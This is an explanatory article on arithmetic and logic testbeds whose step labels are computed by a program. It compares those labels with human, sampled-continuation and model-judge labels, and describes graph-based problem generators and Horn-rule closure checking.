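# Arithmetic and logic testbeds for evaluating reasoning models, with step labels computed by a program

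## Why individual reasoning steps are hard to grade

Arithmetic and logic testbeds are collections of computer-generated problems for studying how language models reason. A program, rather than a person or another model, decides whether each step of a model's working is right. Researchers build these testbeds because the steps of ordinary reasoning are expensive to grade and the usual grading methods produce errors that are hard to detect.

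A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. The sequence of these steps is its trace, which can run from a few lines to many pages and include checks, false starts and changes of plan. Most benchmarks grade only the final answer, using a simple string match against a stored one. Step grading gives each step in the trace a step label, correct or incorrect. The earliest incorrect step is the first error.

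The two kinds of grading can disagree even on a trivial problem. Suppose the question is whether 7 + 5 is even, and the model writes:

- 7 + 5 = 14.
- 14 is even, so the answer is yes.

The first line of this trace is false, and the second follows from it. The final answer is still right because 12 is even, like the correct value, so a grader that checks only the final answer gives the trace full marks.

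Real reasoning traces often contain a wrong step but still reach the correct answer. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts checked model-written solutions to mathematics problems step by step. Among solutions with correct final answers, 3.5% contained a wrong step on grade-school problems, 18.8% on competition problems and 51.8% on the hardest olympiad-level set. The solutions came from open models of 2024, so the percentages are dated. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), a more recent benchmark, still found low-quality or inconsistent reasoning behind 66 of 996 correct answers. Training that rewards only the final answer will reward some of these wrong steps.

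One response is to train a process reward model, which scores the individual steps of a trace. Developers use the scores to choose among candidate solutions, to steer a search, or as a reward in further training. An outcome reward model scores only the finished solution. Uesato and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2022 and found similar final performance on grade-school mathematics. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, harder problems and far more human feedback, and found that step-level training performed clearly better. Their process reward model picked out a correct solution for 78.2% of the test problems.

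That result made step labels valuable, and their supply became the bottleneck. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a 2026 survey, describes the central challenge as getting reliable labels without exhaustive human annotation. Developers usually get labels from human annotators, estimates from sampled continuations, or a language model acting as judge.

### Human annotators

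Lightman and colleagues asked people to mark each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral. Their dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. A positive label meant that the step was correct and reasonable. Neutral covered ambiguous cases, including steps that were technically valid but poor suggestions. A human label therefore reflects a reader's judgement of both whether a step is valid and whether it is sensible.

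Even experts often disagree about where a solution first goes wrong. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues assigned each solution to three annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise, and added up to two more until three of them agreed on the location of the first error. They discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three annotators agreed. Among the flawed solutions they kept in the hardest set, the first three annotators all agreed on only 47.8%, even though they had reference solutions to consult. Discarding the disputed cases makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but it presumably also removes many of the errors that are hardest to see.

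Annotators also sometimes miss errors entirely. In under 1% of cases, the final answer was wrong but the annotators had found no faulty step. Zheng and colleagues could detect these misses because the final answer was wrong, but this check can't detect an overlooked error in a solution that reaches the correct answer.

Individual steps are hard to grade partly because models divide their work unevenly. One step may be a fragment and the next a paragraph with several inferences. Zheng and colleagues had a language model re-divide the solutions before annotation, and *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of scientific and logical reasoning, reports that uneven steps make it hard for annotators to apply a common standard. There is also no single convention for grading steps after the first error, because a step can apply valid algebra to a wrong number.

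Labeling steps also takes a lot of time. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) spent more than 500 hours collecting labels for 1,860 steps in solutions to recent olympiad problems, or about sixteen minutes per step, including reviews.

### Estimates from sampled continuations

Math-Shepherd, which Wang and colleagues introduced soon after PRM800K, labels steps without human readers. It cuts a trace off after some step and has a model complete the solution many times from that point. If K of N completions reach the known answer, the estimate for that step is K/N. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes the two common ways to turn these results into a label. A soft label is the fraction K/N, while a hard label is 1 if at least one completion succeeds and 0 otherwise.

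Both labels are based on the probability of eventual success, given the problem and everything written so far. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines this probability and notes that K/N is only a noisy sample of it, since repeating the procedure from the same point could give a different count. The deeper problem is that eventual success and validity are different properties, which more sampling would not fix. After the false line "7 + 5 = 14", nearly every continuation will still end in "yes", so the false line will get a high score.

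The opposite mistake happens on hard problems. *GenPRM* (2025) notes that a step may be valid even though the completing model is too weak to finish from there. Suppose the model succeeds from a valid step one time in ten, and the labeller draws eight completions. All eight fail with probability 0.9 to the eighth power, or 43%, and the valid step then gets the hard label "incorrect". Now suppose the step is invalid, and the model notices and recovers one time in ten. That step gets the label "correct" 57% of the time. Because the model succeeds equally often in both cases, the number of successful completions cannot distinguish them.

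*SCAN* (2025) attributes the misjudged steps mainly to the limits of the completing model. The number of misjudged steps will vary with the model and the task. When *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) applied the technique to software testing, human inspection overturned 46 of 450 labels, about one in ten.

### A language model as judge

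The third source is the simplest to set up. A developer gives a language model the problem and the trace and asks which steps are wrong. The label then measures whether that model, under that prompt, finds the step acceptable. Model judges can read free prose and don't need a known answer, but they sometimes accept wrong steps and reject correct ones.

Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026), in *Beyond the Answer Key*, tested three open models as judges of worked linear equations. On textbook solutions, the models accepted 92% to 98% of the valid traces. When the researchers added legitimate but unusual moves, such as first doubling both sides of 4x + 7 = 2x − 5 to get 8x + 14 = 4x − 10, the models rejected 76% to 85% of the valid traces. The models seem to have been matching a familiar template more than checking whether each line follows from the last. They were fairly small (the largest has about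 20 billion parameters), and stronger ones may well do better on algebra this easy.

When models grade difficult proofs, their common error is to accept invalid ones. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked leading models of mid-2026 to judge 888 model-written proofs that experts had annotated. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 was more even, accepting 78.9% of the valid proofs and rejecting 73.3% of the invalid ones. Its harmonic mean of those two rates, called balanced F1, was 76.0, the best score when judges only had to decide whether a proof was valid. When they also had to match the experts on where the error was and why it was an error, the best score fell to 65.1, from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The benchmark deliberately kept proofs on which an automatic verifier wavered, so these scores apply to difficult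 cases rather than typical ones.

Hard2Verify separately tests whether models can find the first error in a solution. GPT-5 reached a balanced F1 of 69.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.5. The best process reward model in the test scored 37.3, but it scores 78.3 on ProcessBench, which has easier problems and solutions from weaker models. Pandit and colleagues found that the weaker verifiers marked nearly every step as correct.

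Judges can also be inconsistent. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) reports that language-model judges become more lenient when their context includes earlier audits and repairs. Agreement can be very low when the criterion is vague. *PRO-Step* (2026) audited a judge's labels on traces that mix web-style searches, reasoning and answers. Human reviewers agreed with 84% of the labels overall. A second audit compared the judge's labels with a frontier language model's for each type of step, using kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for answer steps but 0.12 for intermediate reasoning steps, where the judge had to decide whether a passage added "new useful information".

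### The three sources compared

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained process reward models on each kind of label and tested them in two ways. The first test, ProcessBench, measured how well each model located the first error in a solution. The second gave the model eight candidate solutions per problem and counted how often the one it scored highest had the right answer.

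| Source of labels | Training samples | Error location, grade-school problems (F1) | Error location, hardest olympiad set (F1) | Error location, average of four sets (F1) | Right answer picked from eight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Human annotators (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

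The ranking on error location reverses when the task is picking answers, though the margins there are slim. One would expect this if continuation labels teach a model to predict success and human labels teach it to recognise mistakes. The first two rows use the same problems and solutions, so they can be compared directly. The human labels came with different solutions, which may explain part of their advantage. Zhang and colleagues also kept only the cases where the judge and the continuation estimates placed the error in the same position, which were about 40% of the data.

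A process reward model inherits any errors in its training labels, and it can fail badly on tasks unlike those it was trained on. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a model trained on mathematics solutions on traces from logic puzzles, number games and planning tasks. Human reviewers confirmed 9% of the steps it flagged as unsupported. The change of task made this a harsh test, but researchers sometimes have only such a model's scores to work with.

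### Letting a program decide

An alternative to labeling the steps of existing questions is to generate each problem from a formal object, such as a list of arithmetic operations or a set of logical rules, and keep that object. A deterministic program, called an executor, then uses it to compute every intermediate value or derivable fact. Each step's label comes from comparing the step with these results.

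*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach. Each problem gives the model two inputs and an explicit procedure of up to 95 steps, such as adding the inputs, subtracting the second input from the result, then dividing by the second input. With inputs 6 and 2, those three steps give 8, 6 and 3. If a model writes 5 for the second value, that step is wrong, however plausible it looks and whether or not the model later recovers. Because nobody has to be paid to find such errors, labels cost almost nothing, and the benchmark can include 55,000 examples. It also reproduces the phenomenon from the start of this section under controlled conditions. For seven of the models tested, between 12% and 20% of examples had a correct answer despite an incorrect step.

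Some problems allow many valid routes, so a single list of expected values would penalise valid steps that aren't on it. These problems need a checker, a program that uses the problem's rules to accept or reject a step, proof or answer. Mazdarani and Toxtli use one to label their equations. It accepts a new line if that line has the same solutions as the line before, as when both sides are doubled. It also accepts a move that may add false solutions, such as squaring both sides, provided the trace later tests every candidate in the original equation.

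Exact labels of this kind depend on two requirements, and either can hold without the other. The problem must have exact semantics, so that every possible step has a definite verdict, and the program must be able to identify the claim in each step without guesswork. The reasoning passages in *PRO-Step* are trivial to extract because they sit between explicit markers, but no program can compute whether a passage is usefully new. In a logic puzzle, the rules settle every claim, but a model may discuss the puzzle in loose prose, so ARBOR needs a language model to translate each sentence into a formal step before its deterministic engine can check it.

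Panda and colleagues met the second difficulty even with bare arithmetic. One model they tested, gpt-oss-120b, often gave its answer early and showed no working. Others restated the procedure without computing anything, or computed the values without numbering the steps. In a hand check of 150 outputs, counting the visible step markers correctly showed whether the model had carried out too few, too many or exactly enough steps in 132 of them. The main step-by-step results cover only the ten of fifteen models that showed intermediate steps in at least half of their outputs. The executor's correct values were also available for the other five, but those models wrote out too little work to compare with them.

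## Arithmetic problems built as graphs and run by a program

An executor needs the problem in a form it can run, which for arithmetic is usually a directed acyclic graph (DAG). Each node is a number, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second number depends on the first. "Acyclic" means that no path of arrows leads back to its starting point, so no number depends on itself and there is always an order in which a program can compute them all.

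### Generating and running a problem

A simple generator samples a graph, then gives a starting value to each node without incoming arrows and an operation to every other node. It sorts the nodes so that each one comes after its operands, then computes and stores their values in that order.

```
nodes = sample_graph(size, shape)       # arrows run from operand to result
for node in nodes:
    if node has no operands: node.value = random integer
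    else:                    node.op = random choice of +, -, ×

order = topological_sort(nodes)         # operands first
for node in order:
    if node has operands a, b:
        node.value = apply(node.op, a.value, b.value)

query  = choose a node that has operands
needed = {query}
for node in reversed(order):            # trace back from the answer
    if node is in needed: add its operands to needed

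save nodes, order, values, query, needed
```

The sorting step, called a topological sort, repeatedly adds a node whose operands are already in the list. The graph also has to record the order of the operands, because 10 − 3 and 3 − 10 differ. The format in *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026) records this order. A constant node holds a value, and an operation node holds its operation's name and a list of its inputs.

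Here is a small instance, with S6 as the answer:

| Node | Rule | Value | Results that use it | Needed for S6? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | given | 7 | S3, U | yes |
| S2 | given | 3 | S3, S4, U | yes |
| S3 | S1 + S2 | 10 | S4, S5 | yes |
| S4 | S3 − S2 | 7 | S5, S6 | yes |
| S5 | S4 × S3 | 70 | S6 | yes |
| S6 | S5 − S4 | 63 | none (the answer) | yes |
| U | S1 × S2 | 21 | none | no |

The last column comes from tracing the arrows backwards. S6 depends on S5 and S4, S5 on S4 and S3, S4 on S3 and S2, and S3 on S1 and S2. The trace never reaches U, so U is irrelevant even though its value is correct and both its operands are necessary. A solver can compute U at any point after reading the inputs, or leave it out. The four necessary operations have only one order, because each one after the first uses the previous result.

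### What the generator can vary

Because the generator has the whole graph, it can measure several kinds of difficulty and aim for particular values of each.

| Quantity | Meaning | In the instance above |
|---|---|---|
| Number of operations | calculations the answer requires | 4 |
| Longest dependency path | most operations in a row that each need the one before | 4 |
| Width | given values on which the answer depends | 2 |
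| Look-back | how many steps earlier an operand may have been computed | 2 |
| Reuse | values that more than one necessary step needs | S2, S3 and S4 |
| Irrelevant nodes | nodes the answer does not depend on | 1 |

Operation counts from different benchmarks can't be compared directly, because benchmarks count operations differently. The word-problem benchmark iGSM, described below, counts the assignment of a given number as one operation, so this instance would have 6 operations under iGSM's definition.

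The shape of the graph determines how many earlier results a solver must keep. In a chain, each step combines the latest result with a given number, so the solver keeps only one running value. In a tree, each result feeds only one later step, but the solver may have to hold it while working through another branch. A balanced tree with eight inputs, for example, requires holding up to three intermediate results. In a general DAG, a result can feed several later steps, so the solver can't discard it after its first use. S3 is used in both S4 and S5, and S4 is used in both S5 and S6. A solver that recomputed these values each time would need seven operations instead of four.

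A model that writes out its steps has to find the value it needs among those it has already written. Opedal, Shirakami and colleagues (2025) suggest in *MathGAP* that this is partly why branching problems are hard for models. In a chain, the value needed next is the one just written, while in a branching problem its position is less predictable.

### Explicit procedures

The most direct way to present a graph is as a list of instructions. Panda and colleagues name the operation and both operands in every line, so the model doesn't have to decide what to compute or in what order. It still has to find the right earlier values, do the arithmetic and continue to the last line.

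Their generator controls look-back by limiting which values a step can use. The first step adds the two inputs. Each later step takes two different operands from a pool containing the second input and the *k* most recent results, where *k* is the look-back. When *k* is 1, the pool has only two members, so each later step combines the previous result with the second input. The graph is then a chain, and the answer depends on every step.

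At larger look-backs, the generator can produce a result that no later step uses. One of the paper's look-back-2 examples has inputs 8 and 7. Its fourth step computes S6 = S4 − S2 = 1, but the final step is S7 = S2 + S5, which doesn't use S6. The sampling rule implies that, away from the ends of a procedure, about 11% of results at look-back 2 and about 13% at look-back 7 feed no later step. Other results feed only steps that don't affect the answer. The model is still instructed to compute every result, but the answer can depend on fewer steps than the procedure contains, which matters when comparing accuracy across look-backs.

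Other benchmarks also leave out the story but use different notation. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) uses bare assignments between numbered variables. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) uses bracketed expressions such as (((−3) + (−6)) × (9 × 6)) + (−4). Such an expression is a tree whose intermediate results have no names, so the model has to work out the order of operations from the brackets.

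### Word problems rendered from a graph

*Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced iGSM, which generates problems in the style of grade-school mathematics. It starts with a hierarchy of things, such as schools, classrooms and backpacks, and sets links for which can contain which. Each of these links defines a quantity, such as the number of film studios in a particular school. The generator makes some quantities depend on others, writes one sentence for each quantity, and shuffles the sentences.

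Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) give a short example in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. Each manatee has 18 ilea (part of the intestine). Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees. Each estuary has 2 walruses. The task is to find how many organs a salt marsh has.

The model first has to rule out the walruses as irrelevant. It then works out that there are 18 + 3 = 21 manatees per marsh and 21 salivary glands per manatee. No sentence gives the number of organs per manatee, so the model has to classify ilea and salivary glands as organs and add their numbers. Finally, it multiplies organs per manatee by manatees per marsh. iGSM works modulo 23, keeping only the remainder after division by 23, so the last two results are 21 + 18 = 16 and 21 × 16 = 14.

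In iGSM, the model has to work out which quantities to compute, in what order, and how the total is defined, because the problem doesn't give an explicit procedure. A wrong trace can therefore come from misreading the problem as well as from bad arithmetic.

The simple generator above must trace back from the answer before it can count the necessary operations, so it would have to discard problems of the wrong size. iGSM's generator instead works backwards to build the necessary part first. It puts the queried quantity in a list and adds others in front of it, choosing only quantities that a quantity already in the list depends on. If it gets stuck, it adds a dependency or starts again. It then adds more dependencies until the operation count exactly matches the target.

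The generator adds irrelevant quantities last. They may depend on necessary quantities, but necessary quantities never depend on them. About half of the irrelevant quantities may depend only on random constants and other irrelevant quantities. Without this rule, irrelevant quantities would tend to cluster at the end of the computing order, which might help a model spot them.

Ye and colleagues calculate that problems with 21 operations have at least 90 trillion solution templates, even ignoring numbers and wording. They train and test models on different templates, so a model can't succeed by recalling one.

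They trained small models from scratch on iGSM, so those models could learn its stilted English and its categories from examples. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GSM-∞* (also called GSM-Infinite), adapted the design for existing models without such training. Their benchmark replaces phrases like "South Zoo's Penguin" with "penguin in South Zoo". It also adds an instruction to assume that animals the problem doesn't mention don't exist, because otherwise the total number of animals in a zoo would be undefined.

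GSM-Infinite adds reverse problems. A forward problem might give the numbers of lions and monkeys and ask for the total. A reverse problem gives the total and hides one of the parts, so the model has to subtract or, in more complex cases, divide. The generator computes every value before hiding any, so it already has the answer. Some reverse problems lead to quadratic equations with several possible solutions. Zhou and colleagues choose the hidden quantity to make these rare and discard the ones that remain. Reverse problems are harder to label step by step, because a model may write several lines in terms of an unknown *x*, and those lines match no stored value.

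The benchmark can also lengthen a problem with irrelevant quantities. In one sample problem, Bundle Ranch has 3 eagles and twice as many owls, and the question asks for its total number of adult animals, which is 9. Two more sentences define Hamilton Farm's numbers of eagles and owls in terms of Bundle Ranch's. The graph's arrows run only from the ranch to the farm, so these sentences can't change the answer, but they mention the same animals. Zhou and colleagues found that a retrieval program, which selects relevant passages, could filter out generic padding such as "The sky is blue" but could not separate GSM-Infinite's irrelevant sentences from the necessary ones.

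The graph is made before the wording, so researchers can also vary the two separately. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) builds on GSM-Infinite's generator and turns the same graph into word problems with different numbers and settings.

### Proof trees

MathGAP represents a word problem as a proof tree. The leaves are the facts in the problem, each inference rule combines several facts into a new one, and the root is the answer. For example, one rule combines "Alice has 3 apples" and "Bob has 2 more apples than Alice" into "Bob has 5 apples."

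The generator starts at the root, which is the conclusion. It picks a rule that could produce that conclusion, adds the facts the rule requires, and repeats the process for those facts until the tree reaches the chosen size. The leaves become the sentences of the problem, and the root becomes the question. Visiting all the branches that lead to a result before the result itself gives a complete reference trace.

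In one example, Isabella has 17 apples and Lucy has 10 more, so Lucy has 27. John has 11 and Emily has 19, a difference of 8. Lucy has that many more apples than Sam, so Sam has 27 − 8 = 19. The tree has a depth of 2 (the longest path from root to leaf) and a width of 5 (one leaf for each stated fact).

Opedal and colleagues call a tree linear if each step uses at most one derived fact, and nonlinear otherwise. Sam's problem is nonlinear because its last step needs both Lucy's total and the difference between John and Emily. They can change the structure this way while keeping the amount of text roughly constant. A nonlinear problem of depth 3 has ten stated facts, the same number as a linear comparison problem of depth 9.

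MathGAP's standard problems have no irrelevant sentences, and by default the facts appear in the order the proof uses them. The model therefore has less to work out than in iGSM, though it still has to interpret the relations and keep track of the branches. The generator can make the task harder by moving a sentence out of order.

### Keeping the values exact

A stored value is useful as a standard only if a correct solver would get the same number, and rounding makes this difficult. Suppose the worked instance had S4 = S3 ÷ S2, or 10 ÷ 3. A model that writes 3.333 and multiplies by 10 gets 33.33, while the executor stores 33.333…. The two values differ in the third decimal place, although the model's only error was rounding.

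Panda and colleagues include decimal inputs and division, so they need a tolerance. When they check a step against the model's own earlier values, they normally allow a difference of 0.1%. With that limit, the model Magistral Small completes 51.7% of a procedure on average before its first error. Raising the limit to 1% on the same traces increases this to 85.1%, so much of what the stricter setting counts as error is approximation.

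They compare final answers after rounding to three decimal places, which causes problems when answers are very small or very large. Some division problems have answers as small as 10⁻⁴⁴, so a reply of 0 counts as correct. Some multiplication problems have answers as large as 10¹⁹⁰, which a reply in ordinary scientific notation would rarely match.

Problems that only add, subtract and multiply integers need no rounding, but repeated multiplication can make the numbers very large. MathGAP draws its starting quantities from 2 to 20 and only adds and subtracts. GSM-Infinite checks that the values on the path to the answer are positive and have fewer than four digits. It doesn't check the irrelevant values, and Zhou and colleagues noticed that unusual values among them sometimes confused models.

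iGSM's modular arithmetic keeps every value between 0 and 22, however long the problem. In the worked instance, S5 would become 1 instead of 70, and S6 would become 17 instead of 63. The drawback is that accidental matches are more common. Zero is an especially frequent answer because anything multiplied by zero is zero, and Puduppully and colleagues found that always answering 0 scores about 15%. Different quantities also often share a value, so their checker looks at which quantities a step uses as well as at the number it produces.

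Division by zero can arise easily, so a generator needs a rule for it. In the worked instance, S1 and S4 are both 7, so a later step that divided by S4 − S1 would have no answer. The generator can exclude division, redraw any problem with a zero divisor, or store "undefined" and pass it on to every result that depends on it.

Panda and colleagues keep such cases to see whether models handle them, and 5.8% of their examples contain an infinite or undefined value. Their published executor runs each line in Python and skips any line that causes an error. Dividing an ordinary Python number by zero causes an error, so the executor would store no value for that step. Numbers from NumPy, a common numerical library, give infinity or "not a number" instead. The same problem and code can therefore produce different reference values, depending on how the inputs are stored. The step-by-step check avoids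 this by stopping at the first value that is not a finite number.

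## Logic problems built from facts and Horn rules

In a logic problem, the executor works out which statements follow from the given ones, rather than computing a number for every node as it does in an arithmetic problem. The simplest logic testbeds express everything as facts and Horn rules. A fact is an unconditional statement, such as "Alice has fur". A Horn rule, also called a definite clause, derives one fact when all the facts in its condition hold, as in "if Alice has fur and is a vertebrate, then Alice is a mammal".

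The usual notation puts the conclusion first, so `c :- a, b` means that c holds if a and b both hold. Here is a small problem from Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, with shorter names:

- Facts: a, b
- Rules: `c :- a, b`; `d :- c`; `e :- f`
- Goal: d

The closure is the set of all facts derivable from the given facts and rules, here {a, b, c, d}. It doesn't contain e, because deriving e requires f, which is neither given nor derivable.

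The facts in a rule's condition are much like the operands in an arithmetic DAG. But each DAG node has only one formula, whereas several rules can derive the same fact, so a conclusion can have several proofs. Rules can also form loops, such as `c :- d` and `d :- c`, so a program can't always sort the facts beforehand into an order for computing them.

### Computing the closure

Forward chaining starts from the given facts and applies rules until nothing new follows. An efficient version tracks how many facts in each rule's condition are still missing.

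```
for rule in rules:
    rule.missing = number of different facts in rule.condition

closure = empty set
queue   = given facts
while queue is not empty:
    fact = take one item from queue
    if fact is in closure: skip it
    add fact to closure
    for rule in rules with fact in their condition:   # from an index
        rule.missing = rule.missing - 1
        if rule.missing is 0: add rule.conclusion to queue
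```

In the example, the rule for c starts with two missing facts, and the other two rules start with one each. Taking a from the queue lowers the count for c to 1. Taking b lowers it to 0, which puts c in the queue. Taking c lowers the count for d to 0, which puts d in the queue. No rule needs d, so after the program takes it, the queue is empty and the program stops. The rule for e is still missing f.

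Forward chaining on a grounded problem always stops, because the problem mentions finitely many facts and each enters the closure at most once. Rules that form a loop don't prevent this, since the program skips any fact it already has.

The order in which the program takes facts from the queue also doesn't affect the result. A set of facts is closed if it contains the given facts and the conclusion of every rule whose condition it satisfies. Every closed set contains the given facts, so it must also contain each fact that forward chaining derives from them, step by step. The set that forward chaining ends with is itself closed, so it is the smallest closed set. The argument works because a new fact can let more rules apply but can never stop a rule from applying.

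The running time is linear in the size of the grounded problem because the program subtracts at most once for each entry in a condition, and each rule adds its conclusion to the queue at most once. The example's conditions have four entries (a, b, c and f), so the program could subtract up to four times, and it subtracts three times. A simpler program that reread every rule after each new fact could take quadratic time.

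If the program works in rounds and uses new conclusions only from the next round on, it also finds the depth of each fact's shallowest proof. In the example, a and b have depth 0, c has depth 1 and d has depth 2. In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) introduced the RuleTaker datasets and labeled each provable question with this depth.

### Variables and grounding

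Problems in English often use general rules, such as RuleTaker's "If someone is young and round then they are kind." "Someone" is a variable, so the rule stands for one specific rule per person. Grounding replaces the general rule with these specific ones, which contain no variables. A rule with *v* variables over *n* constants (named individuals) has up to *n*^*v* instances, because each variable can take any of *n* values.

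With four people, the rule about kindness has four instances. Clark and colleagues mention a rule that RuleTaker's language cannot express, which says that a person's father's father is their grandfather. This rule has three variables, so it has 64 instances over four people and a million over a hundred. Forward chaining still takes time linear in the size of the grounded problem, but that problem can be far larger than the text a model reads.

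RuleTaker allows at most one variable per rule, which excludes rules such as transitivity. Clark and colleagues chose this limit because rules with more variables were hard to word fluently in English.

Grounding also requires a fixed list of constants. Datalog, the database language whose semantics many of these datasets borrow, ensures this by excluding function terms such as "the father of x". Those terms would generate the father of Bob, the father of the father of Bob, and so on without end.

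### Twin instances

Twin instances are two problems that differ by one small change, which reverses the answer. In the example, replacing `d :- c` with `d :- f` makes d depend on f, which can't be derived. The closure shrinks to {a, b, c}, so d is no longer derivable. The twins have the same facts, number of rules and length, so a model can't use any of these to tell them apart.

Bottman and Oblomkov make twins this way from larger problems, which have 20 possible facts, two facts in each condition, and proofs two or three levels deep. They also compare their reinforcement-learning problems with the evaluation sets and remove duplicates, treating two problems as the same if they differ only in names and rule order.

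A generator has to recompute the closure after each edit, because many edits don't reverse the answer. Replacing c with b in `d :- c` would leave d derivable. If the problem also contained the rule `d :- b`, no edit to `d :- c` could make d underivable.

*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a generator called ScaleLogic. It builds each proof backwards from its conclusion and uses new predicates at every step, so each conclusion has exactly one proof. Removing any one fact or rule from that proof makes the conclusion impossible to derive. The model sees several candidate conclusions and must pick the only one whose proof is intact.

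*Certify What You Plant* (Juran, Kachler and Sileo, 2026) describes fine-tuning small models on many mixtures of logic problems. Whatever the mixture, the models still answered that a conclusion followed when the researchers had removed a premise that every proof needed.

### Certificates for the two answers

A proof certifies that a goal is derivable, but certifying that it is not requires different evidence, such as the closure (the set of all derivable facts) with a reason for each entry.

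| | Goal d derivable | Goal d not derivable |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | `c :- a, b`; `d :- c`; `e :- f` | `c :- a, b`; `d :- f`; `e :- f` |
| Certificate | a: fact; b: fact; c: from a, b; d: from c | a: fact; b: fact; c: from a, b |
| What the checker verifies | Each line is a given fact or follows by a rule from earlier lines, and the goal appears | The list contains every given fact, no rule derives anything missing from it, and the goal does not appear |

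A proof can leave out irrelevant facts and rules. If the problem had a thousand more, the proof of d would still have four lines, and the checker would only have to look up the facts and rules the proof cites. A closure would have to include all the added facts and their consequences, and the checker would have to test every rule.

The worked example is too small to show this difference, and its closure certificate is the shorter of the two. The difference is clearer in the *ProofWriter* datasets (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020), which extend RuleTaker. Problems in one version of the deepest set have an average of 9.8 derivable conclusions, and up to 21, beyond the given facts. Juran and colleagues found that 85% to 90% of the facts in ProofWriter's problems are never used, so a proof can omit most of what a closure must list.

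To check a closure, the checker must test every rule. In the derivable instance, a model could list a, b and c, justify each one correctly, and wrongly conclude that d doesn't follow. The checker can reject this certificate only by finding that `d :- c` applies and d is missing. To check a proof, the checker must instead rule out circular support. With the rules `c :- d` and `d :- c`, a model could derive c and d from each other without establishing either, so the checker requires each line to rest on earlier lines.

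Other arguments can replace the full closure. Any closed set that excludes the goal is enough, even if some of its members aren't derivable, because every closed set contains the closure. One can also argue backwards from the goal. In the twin, the only rule for d needs f, but f isn't a given fact and no rule derives it. This argument is short, but the checker has to search the whole list of rules to confirm "only" and "no rule". If many rules lead to the goal, the argument has to rule out each one.

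The checker rejects a certificate both when a model gives a faulty proof of a derivable goal and when it tries to prove an underivable one, so a rejection does not show whether the goal is derivable. The executor can distinguish the two cases because it has computed the closure. Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments with training rewards depend on this distinction.

### "Not derivable" and "false"

A goal can be underivable without being false. The facts and rules in the twin are all satisfied if only a, b and c hold, but also if a through f all hold, so the problem leaves d open. Horn rules alone can never make a statement false, because a world in which every statement holds satisfies every rule.

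A dataset that asks whether statements are true or false needs a convention for statements that can't be derived from the facts and rules. RuleTaker uses the closed-world assumption, which counts them as false. Under the open-world assumption, a statement is unknown if neither it nor its negation can be derived. Tafjord and colleagues provide versions of their problems for both conventions. Bottman and Oblomkov ask only whether the goal can be derived, so they don't need either convention.

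The closed-world convention can conflict with ordinary English. Clark and colleagues give the example "If my car does not have gas then it is not working." With no other information, the closed-world answer is that the car is not working, because nothing shows that it has gas. "There is no way to tell" is a sensible answer in ordinary English, but it doesn't match the label, so a fair test has to state the convention in the prompt.

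Models can also learn a convention in training and misapply it to other text. Juran and colleagues included, in some of their training mixtures, problems that list every fact about a small world. Models trained on these mixtures began to treat undecided statements in FOLIO, a human-annotated logic dataset, as contradicted. The researchers largely fixed this by hiding some of the facts during training.

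### What a richer language costs

Horn rules cannot express "either", "not" or "there is some". Adding any of these can remove a guarantee that lets a program compute the labels exactly and with little compute.

With disjunction, there is no longer a single smallest set of facts that satisfies the rules. Suppose a rule says that every pet is a cat or a dog. For a given pet, one minimal set of facts contains "cat" and another contains "dog", and neither is the closure. To show that the pet is a mammal, a solver has to assume that it is a cat and derive "mammal", then do the same for "dog". With *k* independent choices, there can be 2^*k* combinations. Step labels also become more complicated, because "it is a cat" is correct only in the case that assumes it. The machine-generated proofs in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) therefore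 mark the scope of every conditional subproof and every proof by contradiction.

Under negation as failure, "not b" means that b can't be derived. Adding a fact can therefore undo an earlier conclusion. Given the rule "c if not b", adding b removes the rule's support for c, so the program must finish deciding b before it applies the rule. A problem is stratified if its rules can be put in layers so that every negated statement is decided before a rule uses it. The rules "p if not q" and "q if not p" can't be layered this way, and they are equally consistent with only p being true and only q being true.

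Clark and colleagues meant to discard all unstratified problems, but Tafjord and colleagues found that a bug had let a few through, so some problems had more than one valid set of answers. Other problems had negated facts, or rules such as "If someone is not blue then Bob is happy", neither of which Datalog allows. Tafjord and colleagues regenerated the data to fix these faults. A bug in the program can also make its labels wrong, so independent checks are valuable. Juran and colleagues later re-derived the answers to all 11,376 ProofWriter true/false questions they tested.

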